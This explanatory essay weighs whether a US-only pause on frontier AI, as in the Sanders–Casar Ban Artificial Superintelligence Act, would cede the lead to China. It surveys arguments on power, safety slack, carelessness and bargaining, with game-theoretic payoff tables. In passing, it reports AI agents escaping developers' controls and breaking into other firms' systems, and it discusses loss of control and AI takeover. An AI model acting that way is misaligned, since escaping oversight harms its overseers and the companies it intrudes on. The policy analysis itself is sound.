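# Would an AI pause by democracies alone hand the lead to authoritarian rivals?

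## What a pause by democracies alone would be

In a pause by democracies alone, the United States, with or without its allies, would halt or markedly slow development of the most capable AI while China remained free to continue. No country has adopted such a policy, but a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would create one. A common objection is that such a pause would give an authoritarian government the lead in a technology that may determine the balance of power.

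### Frontier AI and the reasons for slowing it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the research that produces their successors. A general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, whereas older programs each did one job. Developers train such a system with an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its outputs. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips. Lawmakers like compute as a measure because they can count the operations that go into a model before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

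People who want development slowed have two connected fears. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published in September 2026, argues that once models are more capable than the people who train them, those people have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will. This does not follow from greater capability alone, because a very capable system could still do as its makers wish. The fear also assumes that developers cannot reliably give their systems the aims they intend.

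The other fear is that AI will speed up the building of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. This has begun in part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the models of Anthropic, a leading American developer, were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Del Schlangen's account in the libertarian magazine Reason. Faster progress leaves less time to find faults in one generation of models before the next arrives, and a pause is supposed to restore that time. The debate revived after the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their developers' controls and broke into other companies' systems.

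The lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in months of progress. A follower ten months behind would need ten months at its normal speed to reach the leader's current level. Suppose the United States leads China by ten months and American developers stop for six. If Chinese developers continue at their normal speed, the lead shrinks to four months. If they progress at only half that speed during the pause, it shrinks to seven. Months are a crude unit, though, because when AI is itself speeding up research, a four-month lead can be a wider gap in ability than it was a few years earlier.

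### Four policies

People use the word "pause" for policies that differ in whom they bind and in what they stop.

| Policy | Whose developers it binds | What it stops | What goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full national halt | One country's | Development of new frontier systems | Use of existing systems; all work in rival states |
| National pacing | One country's | Frontier research above a set speed | Slower training and deployment; all work in rival states |
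| Allied pause | Those of several allied countries | Either of the above, in every member country | All work in rival states |
| Coordinated pause | Those of the rival states too | Whatever the parties agree to stop, on terms each can check | Whatever the agreement permits |

A full halt, pacing and an allied pause all count here as national pauses, because none of them binds China. Allies matter because developers under a halt in one country could move to a friendly one, and because firms in allied countries make much of the equipment and many of the chips that frontier training depends on. An allied pause therefore closes some gaps that a purely American one would leave open.

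Pacing has supporters within the AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for it in September 2026. Martin traces the industry's preference for pacing over pausing to a fatalistic view that someone will invent the technology sooner or later, so an indefinite stop is impractical and the best anyone can do is slow development enough to get the guardrails right first. Martin also describes the American companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each might accept restraint but none will slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. A law could solve that problem inside the United States by binding every American company at once. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so the coordinated pause is an attempt to solve the same problem between them by treaty.

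### The worry, step by step

The objection to a national pause is a chain of four claims.

1. The pause slows frontier development in the democracies.
2. Developers in rival states keep going.
3. The lead shrinks or reverses.
4. The outcome is worse than the pause's safety gain can repay.

The conclusion needs all four, and each can fail for a different reason. Even the first could fail, because a pause with a high compute threshold might still let companies make a good deal of progress below it.

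On the second point, a rival that is free to continue may not progress at full speed. Rival speed is the unpaused country's rate of progress during the pause divided by its normal rate. It could fall below one if Chinese developers rely on American work, for example through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and cheaply copies part of its ability. It could also rise above one if Beijing saw an opening and spent more. A country that pauses can still slow a rival that it cannot make pause, for instance by refusing to sell it chips.

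The third claim confuses shrinking a lead with losing it. If the democracies' lead shrinks from ten months to four, they are still ahead. The objection depends on a real chance that democracies no longer hold the lead when somebody builds decisive systems, meaning AI powerful enough to settle who holds power for a long time afterwards. Here, displacement means how much the pause lowers the probability that democracies hold the lead at that moment. A short pause may cause hardly any displacement if the lead is long, but a lot if it is narrow.

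The fourth claim compares the safety gain from a pause with the harm of an authoritarian lead multiplied by the displacement, so looking at China alone cannot settle it. The safety gain is the improvement in expected outcome from using the pause to make AI systems safer. The worst harm of an authoritarian lead is lock-in, a state of affairs, such as one regime's rule, that advanced AI makes very hard to reverse. For a given safety gain, someone who thinks lock-in is likely under a Chinese lead will accept only a little displacement, while someone who expects the first uncontrolled system to be a disaster for everybody, whichever country builds it, will accept much more.

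The debate is almost wholly about the United States and China, though in principle the pausing democracy and the authoritarian rival could be any such states. The four companies that Martin names as the top of the industry (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) are all American, and the developers closest behind them are Chinese. A British or French pause would barely affect progress at the frontier, and Russia has no developer close enough to take the lead. President Donald Trump also compared the United States with China when he said on 22 September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses human ability.

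### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The day after Trump spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would impose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both.

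*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, or ten trillion trillion calculations. It would start immediately and end once the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly Washington can staff a new cabinet department and write regulations. If Chinese developers continue at their normal speed, each month of delay in hiring would shorten the lead by a month.

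The ban's scope is harder to define. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on 3 September, included in superintelligence any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Press accounts of the bill as introduced describe a system that exceeds human performance. The difference matters because a system that equals people is likely to arrive before one that outperforms them. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

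Another clause may apply to AI that already exists. The bill lists six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of them. In Reason, Schlangen notes that, according to the sponsors' press release, today's models automate research, and he concludes that the bill would outlaw what frontier companies are building now. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. But if Schlangen is right, American laboratories would lose the systems they use to speed up their own work, while Chinese laboratories kept theirs. That would shrink the American lead more than a stop to new training runs alone. Of the four policies in the table, the bill comes closest to a full national halt, and it may go further.

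No part of the pause or the ban depends on what China does. Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds allied coordination and export controls as tools for the same end. These are only duties to try, and American developers would remain under the pause and the ban even if the talks failed.

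The sponsors would prefer China to be bound too. In a post of 20 September, Sanders (2026) urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping that would establish both a pause and a ban, and compared it to the nuclear agreement between Reagan and Gorbachev. Casar, in Grabien's clip *Dem Rep. Casar*, also called for international agreements like those of the Cold War. The sponsors argue for a coordinated pause in their speeches, but the pause in their bill is a national one. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Roll Call quotes the reply that voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the objection about China,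 which would apply just as well to a strict and perfectly enforced law.

Some opponents leave China aside and object that a pause would sacrifice AI's benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in a statement (ITIF 2026) that a ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families. Those losses would also count against a coordinated pause, so they do not help in choosing between pausing alone and pausing together.

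As of early December 2026, the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. No vote followed Sanders's speech on 2 December, and he plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Its prospects are still poor because Trump, who has resisted calls for closer oversight of AI, could veto it. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, hoping to win some Republican votes. His description doesn't make that version conditional on China either.

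### The question of sign

In the December speech, Sanders granted that the experts' fears might turn out to be misplaced, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). That reasoning settles the question only if pausing is the safe choice, which is in dispute. A pause has a positive sign if it makes the expected outcome (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) better than it would be without a pause, and a negative sign if it makes it worse. A policy can reduce the risk it was designed for and still have a negative sign, because it can raise another risk by more.

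Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a pause American developers are certain to build decisive systems first, with a 20 percent chance of losing control of them. A pause gives them time to halve that risk to 10 percent, but it also creates a 50 percent chance that an authoritarian rival gets there first. The rival, which hasn't taken the extra time, has a 30 percent chance of losing control. The overall risk with the pause is half of 10 percent plus half of 30 percent, or 20 percent, the same as without it. Because the pause doesn't reduce this risk and adds the political harm of a possible authoritarian lead, it does more harm than good. If the chance of losing the lead is 10 percent instead, the overall risk of losing control falls to 12 percent, and the pause is harmful only if an authoritarian lead is bad enough to outweigh that eight-point drop.

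The example assumes that developers use the time well. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, responded to Sanders's call by asking "Pause to do what?" and argued that a pause could raise the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). If American developers learn nothing during the pause, their own risk stays at 20 percent, and a one-in-ten chance of losing the lead to the more reckless rival raises the total risk to 21 percent.

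## The case that a pause by democracies alone would do harm

In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson describes an argument he kept hearing about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The argument is valid, but this version gives no support for its premise that America can't slow down alone.

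The political version of this case is about winning. Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage" and agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy names two ways to win: reaching superintelligence first, and owning the open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) on which everyone else builds. A country that loses the market for open models loses customers and influence, but it can win them back. The more serious case against pausing alone is about irreversible losses.

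Some people who want AI slowed accept that a pause by democracies alone would do harm. Dario Amodei supports pacing, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Four arguments support this concern, and they differ in how far the democracies' lead must shrink before a pause does harm.

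| Argument | Harm | Must China overtake? |
|---|---|---|
| Power | An authoritarian state uses decisive AI for conquest or permanent repression | Yes, in the main version |
| Slack | The leader has too little time for safety at the critical moment and loses control | No, a narrower lead is enough |
| Carelessness | A less careful developer reaches the dangerous stage first | Yes, except for harm from models it gives away |
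| Bargaining | The democracies have less to offer or threaten in talks | No, a narrower lead is enough |

### Decisive power in the wrong hands

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early statement of the power argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then put a state as far ahead of its rivals as the American-led coalition was ahead of Iraq in 1991, a gap in technology he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

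He thinks such an advantage would defeat even nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

The other half of Aschenbrenner's argument is that a Chinese lead could result in lock-in because AI would strengthen repression at home. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes stop obeying. A robotic force programmed for perfect obedience would end the risk of coups and revolts, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner defends democracy because he thinks nobody knows the right values, so people should keep institutions that can correct their own mistakes. He grants that the Chinese Communist Party might leave other countries alone even with superintelligence, but he is unwilling to stake everything on it.

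Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip export controls and disrupted the distillation of American models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When American companies make a leap in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States has not acted and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster across its economy and army, its hackers get deeper into foreign infrastructure, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries.

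The paper's recommendations concern chips, distillation and exports, but its two futures also show that the harm from a pause depends on its timing. If American developers stopped for six months while China continued at normal speed, a lead of 12 to 24 months would shrink to 6 to 18 months, while a lead of three months would become a three-month deficit. Someone who accepts the whole paper could therefore still favour a pause once the lead is long enough for American developers to stay ahead.

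Anthropic allows that China might even overtake America in the second future, but it doesn't need that to count this future as a defeat. In the detailed scenario Chinese models are still slightly weaker, and faster adoption makes up for it. This extends the power argument to a merely narrower lead, but it also weakens the link between having the best model and having the most power. If China can make up for weaker models by using them better, so can a democracy that has fallen a little behind. The paper even warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Without a finish line, a country can regain a lead that it has lost. Aschenbrenner's version is harsher because his has a point of no return. (Anthropic is also an interested party, since the controls it asks for would hold back its Chinese competitors.)

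In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China carries on, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginally better model would turn into military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy and logistics.

Aschenbrenner does offer a mechanism, but his own figures limit what it can prove. At his rate of a century of progress in a decade, a six-month lead would be worth about five years of military technology. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than the gap in the Gulf War. For a lead of months to be decisive, his argument also needs a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that systems go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in a few months. He considers this plausible. Most proposed pauses would change the lead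 by months, not years, so the power argument against them is only about as strong as this premise.

### Less time at the critical moment

Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on AI risk, argues that a pause could make disaster more likely even if the democracies stay ahead throughout. His argument appears in a comment on *What if we just didn't build AGI* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.) The closer the international race is when AGI arrives, the less slack there is for alignment, the work of giving AI the aims its makers intend. An American slowdown makes the race closer unless an agreement with enough backing binds both sides. Shulman calls this a "serious catastrophe-increasing effect" of unilateral pauses that come early and do little to reduce risk.

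The argument is that a pause uses up a country's lead, leaving less time for delay later, when it is worth more. A country that is ten months ahead can delay for a total of ten months and still finish first. If it uses six of those months early, it has only four left for the end, when researchers can study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones and use those systems to help with the work.

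Aschenbrenner reasons the same way, though he thinks it may be necessary to delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or to move a large share of compute from building stronger systems to alignment. A country with a healthy lead, which he puts at about two years, could use part of it for this. With a lead of two months, he expects the United States to race ahead with no margin for safety. Anthropic adds that a close race also reduces the willingness to take precautions, since companies feel pressure to release models without careful checks and governments become reluctant to regulate.

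Shulman compares the early pause to one-sided nuclear disarmament. He supports treaties that cut nuclear arsenals, but he would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons at once. NATO would then face extortion by Russia and China, and the remaining nuclear states could still go to war with one another. He thinks a smaller cut that leaves a deterrent in place can be a good gesture, because a deterrent doesn't need many weapons.

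The comparison with nuclear disarmament overstates how much a country gives up by pausing. The country would keep the AI models it already has, so a pause is closer to a halt in building new warheads. The comparison also leaves out the main reason for pausing, which is the fear that AI systems will escape human control and turn on their owners, as warheads do not. A country that pauses may therefore be giving up a source of danger to itself rather than a source of protection.

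Another commenter replied to Shulman that the argument could fail in three ways: the rival might pause too, it might slow down because it had been copying the leader, or it might gain such a commanding lead that it had more slack than anyone had before. Shulman thought a matching pause and a commanding Chinese lead were possible but unlikely. He saw some truth in the point about copying, but he still expected the gap to close, and most of the slowing to come early, when it helps least. The slack argument is strongest when a pause leaves the two countries level. It is weaker if the pause lasts so long that China pulls far ahead, because China would then have plenty of slack and might use it for safety.

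A more basic difficulty is that a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it is willing to use it to slow down. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that developers who reach human-level AI will be under so much pressure that they will talk themselves into continuing. They would be weighing an uncertain risk of killing everyone against the certain ruin of their profit prospects, while knowing that some other company might build the dangerous system anyway.

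The problem is worse because the American lead over China doesn't belong to any single company. If the leading American developer stopped for six months, its American competitors would probably overtake it before any Chinese company did. Only the government, or the companies acting together, can use the national lead to pause. Shulman's argument relies on governments using their power over AI companies at the critical moment. A government that had let development run at full speed would then have to stop it when excitement and fear were greatest.

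*AI pause: the case for ASAP* doubts that anyone could stop so precisely, since stopping takes time and development would continue in the meantime. It also suggests that pausing now would make a later pause more likely. Shulman has argued the opposite, that a pause that achieved little would make people ignore the next call for one. No country has yet paused frontier AI, so neither prediction has been tested directly.

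This reply lowers the value of the months saved, though it doesn't refute the slack argument. If the chance that anyone would use a six-month lead for safety at the end is only one in three, the lead is worth two months of safety work in expectation, so an early pause needs to achieve much less to be the better choice.

The argument also weakens as the critical moment approaches. Shulman was originally discussing the 2023 open letter that called for a pause on the largest models. He points out that the letter was nominally global but in practice applied only to the leading American laboratory. A pause in 2027 would come much later in the development of AI. Someone who expects decisive systems within a year or two may not consider that early at all, and would have little reason to keep saving the lead for later.

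### A less careful rival

If China pulls ahead, Chinese developers will reach the dangerous stage first. According to the carelessness argument, they would handle it worse, and everyone would suffer because an uncontrolled AI system would not stay inside China. Aschenbrenner adds that a country willing to be less cautious could get through the intelligence explosion faster. Carelessness could therefore also help China keep its lead.

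The argument holds only if Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to lose control of their AI. Otherwise, which country came first would make no difference to that risk. Anthropic supports the claim that they differ by pointing to Chinese companies' thinner safety testing and to models that more often comply with harmful requests. But companies can be careless from habit or from haste, and Chinese developers are currently trying to catch up, so their behavior now is weaker evidence of what they would do with a comfortable lead. Haste should ease as their lead grows, so after a long American pause the argument would depend mostly on Chinese developers being careless out of habit.

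One version of the argument does not depend on China overtaking the United States. Chinese companies often release capable models with open weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. An American lead gives defenders time to prepare before such models arrive. Anthropic cites the example of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it shared with selected partners in April 2026. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. If a pause narrows the lead, defenders will have less time to do such work before attackers can get a similar model for free. A pause could avoid most of this harm by letting defenders keep using the best existing models, but they would still lack the stronger models that would have been built without it.

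### Less to bargain with

The bargaining argument holds that a pause would make it harder to get a good agreement that also bound China, which might have made the pause harmless. Aschenbrenner thinks it fanciful to expect a safety treaty while the race is close, because any government that took AI seriously enough to sign would also understand that a few months' advantage could be decisive. It would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other side to do the same. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when each side kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much from a secret programme.

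His alternative is to win first and negotiate afterwards. Once it is clear that China will lose, the United States would offer to leave the Chinese government alone and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In exchange, China would accept limits on dangerous technology and common safety rules. He models this on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear power and American military strength backed the deal. Anthropic takes a milder position. It supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety now, but thinks such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

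This applies especially to a pause that doesn't depend on what China does. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the United States would enter negotiations having already given up what Beijing might have made concessions to get. It could still threaten to resume development, but only if Congress was ready to change the law, and the threat would weaken as China caught up.

A country about to lose everything has options other than accepting terms, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He himself warns of last-ditch sabotage and strong incentives to strike first. China would also have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that no longer needed anything from it, and a country on the verge of complete dominance has little reason to offer generous terms. A lead probably helps in negotiations, but a bigger lead doesn't necessarily help more. Some supporters of a pause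 draw the opposite conclusion from Aschenbrenner about timing. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants an immediate pause partly because it would show China that the United States is serious.

### What the time would be for

All four arguments are about the harm a pause would do. Dwarkesh Patel asked Sanders about the benefit in September: "Pause to do what?" If developers and governments have no use for the extra months, a pause isn't worth even a small loss of lead.

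In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he once had the same objection. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so using them to study the dangers of advanced AI would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough, and misbehave in enough revealing ways, for researchers to learn a great deal from them. In his view, an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

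That answer is a better argument for pacing than for a full halt. Amodei wants companies to keep training models but to give themselves and outside evaluators more time to check them. A halt would leave safety researchers with only the models they already had, which would become less useful as a guide to later ones. If the "precursor" clause in the Sanders and Casar bill covers today's frontier models, researchers would lose even those.

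Lifland believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement. If Lifland is right, democracies that paused alone would have to either resume with most of the alignment problem unsolved or give up their lead. This dilemma is less severe if, as Amodei thinks, a year or two would achieve a lot.

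A pause with a narrower purpose might avoid it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel in November that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. As Patel summarises the argument in *Paul Christiano* (2026), China could otherwise steal a superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and American companies could then no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Spending months on security would nominally shorten the American lead but could leave the United States with more of it to use, because a lead that China can steal is worth little for any of the purposes in this debate.

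## The case that such a pause would be worth its cost

Some supporters of a pause deny that the lead is worth keeping, which the case against pausing alone depends on. They argue that if nobody can control the AI at the end of the race, it will harm every country no matter who builds it, so democracies would lose nothing by falling behind.

### Whether it matters who builds an uncontrollable system

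Suppose American and Chinese developers are equally likely to lose control of decisive AI systems. Then who builds them first matters only if the winner keeps control. If the chance of losing control is 95 percent, the lead is worth a twentieth of its value when control is certain. At 50 percent it is worth half, and at 10 percent it is worth nine tenths. This argument for a pause is therefore almost conclusive for people who think disaster is nearly certain, but it has almost no force for those who put the risk at one in ten.

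In surveys, the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, according to Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Those surveys predate today's systems, and the figure may well be too low, but the argument works on its own only if the true risk is several times higher.

The lead also regains some value if the rival is more likely to cause extinction. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) gives an example in which humanity has a 50 percent chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent chance if your competitor does. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) Even with risks this high, coming first lowers the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, apart from any political benefit.

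The argument has another gap, even if disaster is nearly certain. It shows that a pause would sacrifice little, but not that it would achieve anything. If China builds the uncontrollable system ten months later, everybody dies ten months later. To do lasting good, a pause must also make the system safer or reduce the chance that anyone builds it.

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Nicholas Decker, 2026) starts from a much lower estimate of the danger and reaches the opposite conclusion. Decker applies Shulman's slack argument to companies, which he argues need a lead before they can take costly precautions such as closer monitoring. He could accept all the arithmetic above, because he disagrees with the pessimists mostly about how probable the danger is.

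### Grace's three games

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote her essay in December 2022, when few people who worried about AI wanted to slow it down. She was answering, among others, the blogger Scott Alexander, who had listed the risk of losing an arms race as one reason for disliking the idea.

Grace replies that people call this an arms race without checking the payoffs. In a simple arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Each player is therefore better off building, whatever the other does. Grace next considers a "suicide race", in which any building destroys everything both players own, so nobody has a reason to build, even against an opponent who does. In her third game, building has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the players carry on as in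 the arms race.

The table gives one player's average result in each game.

| Game | Neither builds | You build alone | Rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50 percent chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

At 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other. Likewise, once Carlsmith adds to his example that extinction is only 10 percent likely if neither country rushes, a country should hold back if its rival does and rush if its rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects the other to cooperate has no reason to cheat.

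That helps the case for a treaty much more than the case for pausing alone. Grace chose 50 percent only as an illustration. Under her payoffs, a player should build regardless of what its rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and copy its rival if the chance is between 45 and 90 percent. A player should refuse to build even when its rival builds only if the chance is above 90 percent, and democracies would be in that position if they paused and China did not.

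Two of her simplifications make that test too strict, though. She counts defeat as being as bad as extinction, at ten units each. If defeat is half as bad, the threshold falls from 90 to 80 percent. She also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, whereas Carlsmith points out that one country's safety work might fail when another's succeeds. If each country has an independent 50 percent chance of destroying everything, the chance that at least one does is 75 percent. With both changes, building alongside a rival loses 8.5 units on average and holding back loses 7.5, so stopping alone is the better choice even at a 50 percent risk. This assumes that both countries run their systems. If the first to succeed can stop the other from finishing, the second risk never arises.

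Grace also built a more detailed spreadsheet model, in which she found a case for restraint at much lower risk. In this example, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts all its effort into more capable AI and none into safety. If it wins, there is a 5 percent chance that it chooses a terrible lock-in where your side would choose a tolerable one. A full commitment to safety cuts your chance of finishing first from 50 percent to zero. In her model you should still go as slowly as possible, although most people would guess that you should race. This is because half the benefit of your safety work reaches the rival, and a fairly safe win by the rival is better than an unsafe win by you.

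This is the closest the essay comes to arguing for a pause by democracies alone, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rival receives the safety research and uses it. If American laboratories sent their researchers home during the pause, there would be no research to share. Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause by a single company in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, and would move its staff to alignment and product work for much the same reason. The second assumption is the 5 percent figure. Anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent dictatorship would choose a far larger number.

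Grace says that her models probably aren't very good, and claims only that the answer depends on assumptions that reasonable people disagree about. In 2022 she could "go either way" on slowing AI in the near term, and tentatively guessed that it was a good idea. She has since become much more confident. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of regulating too little.

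### The footrace

A close race makes each country more anxious to speed up, but the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think it should make them less so. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 and led many Americans to call for racing harder.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts 9.5 miles ahead should run. If both runners start together and can agree to cancel the race, they should. A near tie makes the prize less likely and death more likely. Likewise, a country that fears permanent domination more than it wants permanent supremacy should prefer to keep things as they are.

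They then consider the objection that a larger lead in AI may bring disproportionately larger rewards, unlike in a footrace, where the margin of victory doesn't matter. Perhaps AI that is 5 percent better brings 5 percent more of the world's output, while AI that is 10 percent better brings 20 percent more. In a race with this kind of "momentum", each step ahead is worth more than the one before, so a country with a comfortable lead should race harder. But when the two sides are level, an extra step brings very little, and the opponent can match it.

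The two pictures of the race support a truce for opposite reasons. In the original footrace, where the smallest lead decides the winner, a little extra speed is worth most at a tie, and the runners want a truce because racing is such a terrible gamble. With momentum, a little extra speed is worth least at a tie, so the runners give up little by agreeing to a truce. A country that pauses briefly on its own from a level position would lose little if returns really are flat near a tie, but it could lose everything in the original footrace.

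Goldstein and Salib do not recommend that any country stop alone, because it would still be harmed if its rival kept going. They propose a joint laboratory at the frontier, with one American and one Chinese chief executive, equal control and an equal share of the revenue. Each country would also need enough access to the other's best work to be confident that nobody had a stronger system in secret. As a precedent for the inspections, they point to New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, though they admit that its inspections broke down after the invasion of Ukraine. Their argument gives the United States good reason to offer a truce, but the plan needs China's agreement, so the United States should not act as though it already had it.

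### What the leader's restraint does to the rest

Supporters of a pause often say the leader sets the pace for everyone. This is true without any assumption about China if the pause is shorter than the lead. Suppose the United States is ten months ahead and pauses for six. Its developers still reach decisive systems first, but six months later than they would have, so the world has six more months to prepare.

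If the pause is longer than the lead, the delay it gains depends on how fast rivals move. In a 24-month pause with China at its normal speed, Chinese developers reach the decisive stage only ten months after the Americans would have reached it, so the other 14 months add no delay. If Chinese developers drop to half speed because they have less American work to copy, the delay could be as long as 22 months. The claim that the leader sets the pace therefore holds for short pauses, but for long ones it depends on the evidence about how much followers rely on leaders.

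Grace thinks even a short delay could be very valuable. A year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny fraction of them has to be used well for the delay to be worthwhile. Rivalries between countries also change, and public opinion can sometimes shift as quickly as it did in February 2020, when people began to take the coronavirus seriously. All this is plausible, but the delay would use up some of the lead that Shulman would rather save for the end.

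### Talking a race into being

In a stag hunt, each side's choice can depend on what it expects the other to do. If Americans say China will obviously race, and build accordingly, China has good reason to race. Carlsmith says such predictions could be self-fulfilling, and thinks cooperation becomes more likely the more credibly a country shows it is willing to do its part. A one-sided pause would be a credible signal of that willingness, but it would require a large sacrifice.

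Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He objects to the plan for careful AI companies to race ahead and make the most dangerous systems safe before anyone else builds them. He thinks this amounts to the same plan as open nationalism, since in both cases people who believe they are the good guys speed up to stay ahead of the bad guys. The other side can reason the same way. Buterin judges a rule by whether the world would be better if everyone followed it, and the world plainly wouldn't be better if every country raced because it trusted itself most. But a rule that would be good if everyone followed it can still disadvantage a country that follows it alone.

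Grace offers evidence that countries can hold back without a treaty. Cloning and genetically modifying humans might make a country more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues them, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. She also observes that the whole world "coordinates" on not eating sand, because almost nobody wants to eat it. Similarly, if powerful AI is likely to kill its owners, good information alone might be enough to stop everyone from building it. But a government that thinks it can keep control of AI has much less reason to avoid it, and Carlsmith accepts that a country that doesn't believe in the risk may rush ahead whatever others do. The comparison with cloning also makes restraint look easier than it would be with AI, since cloned children would take decades to give a country any advantage, while AI companies earn money now.

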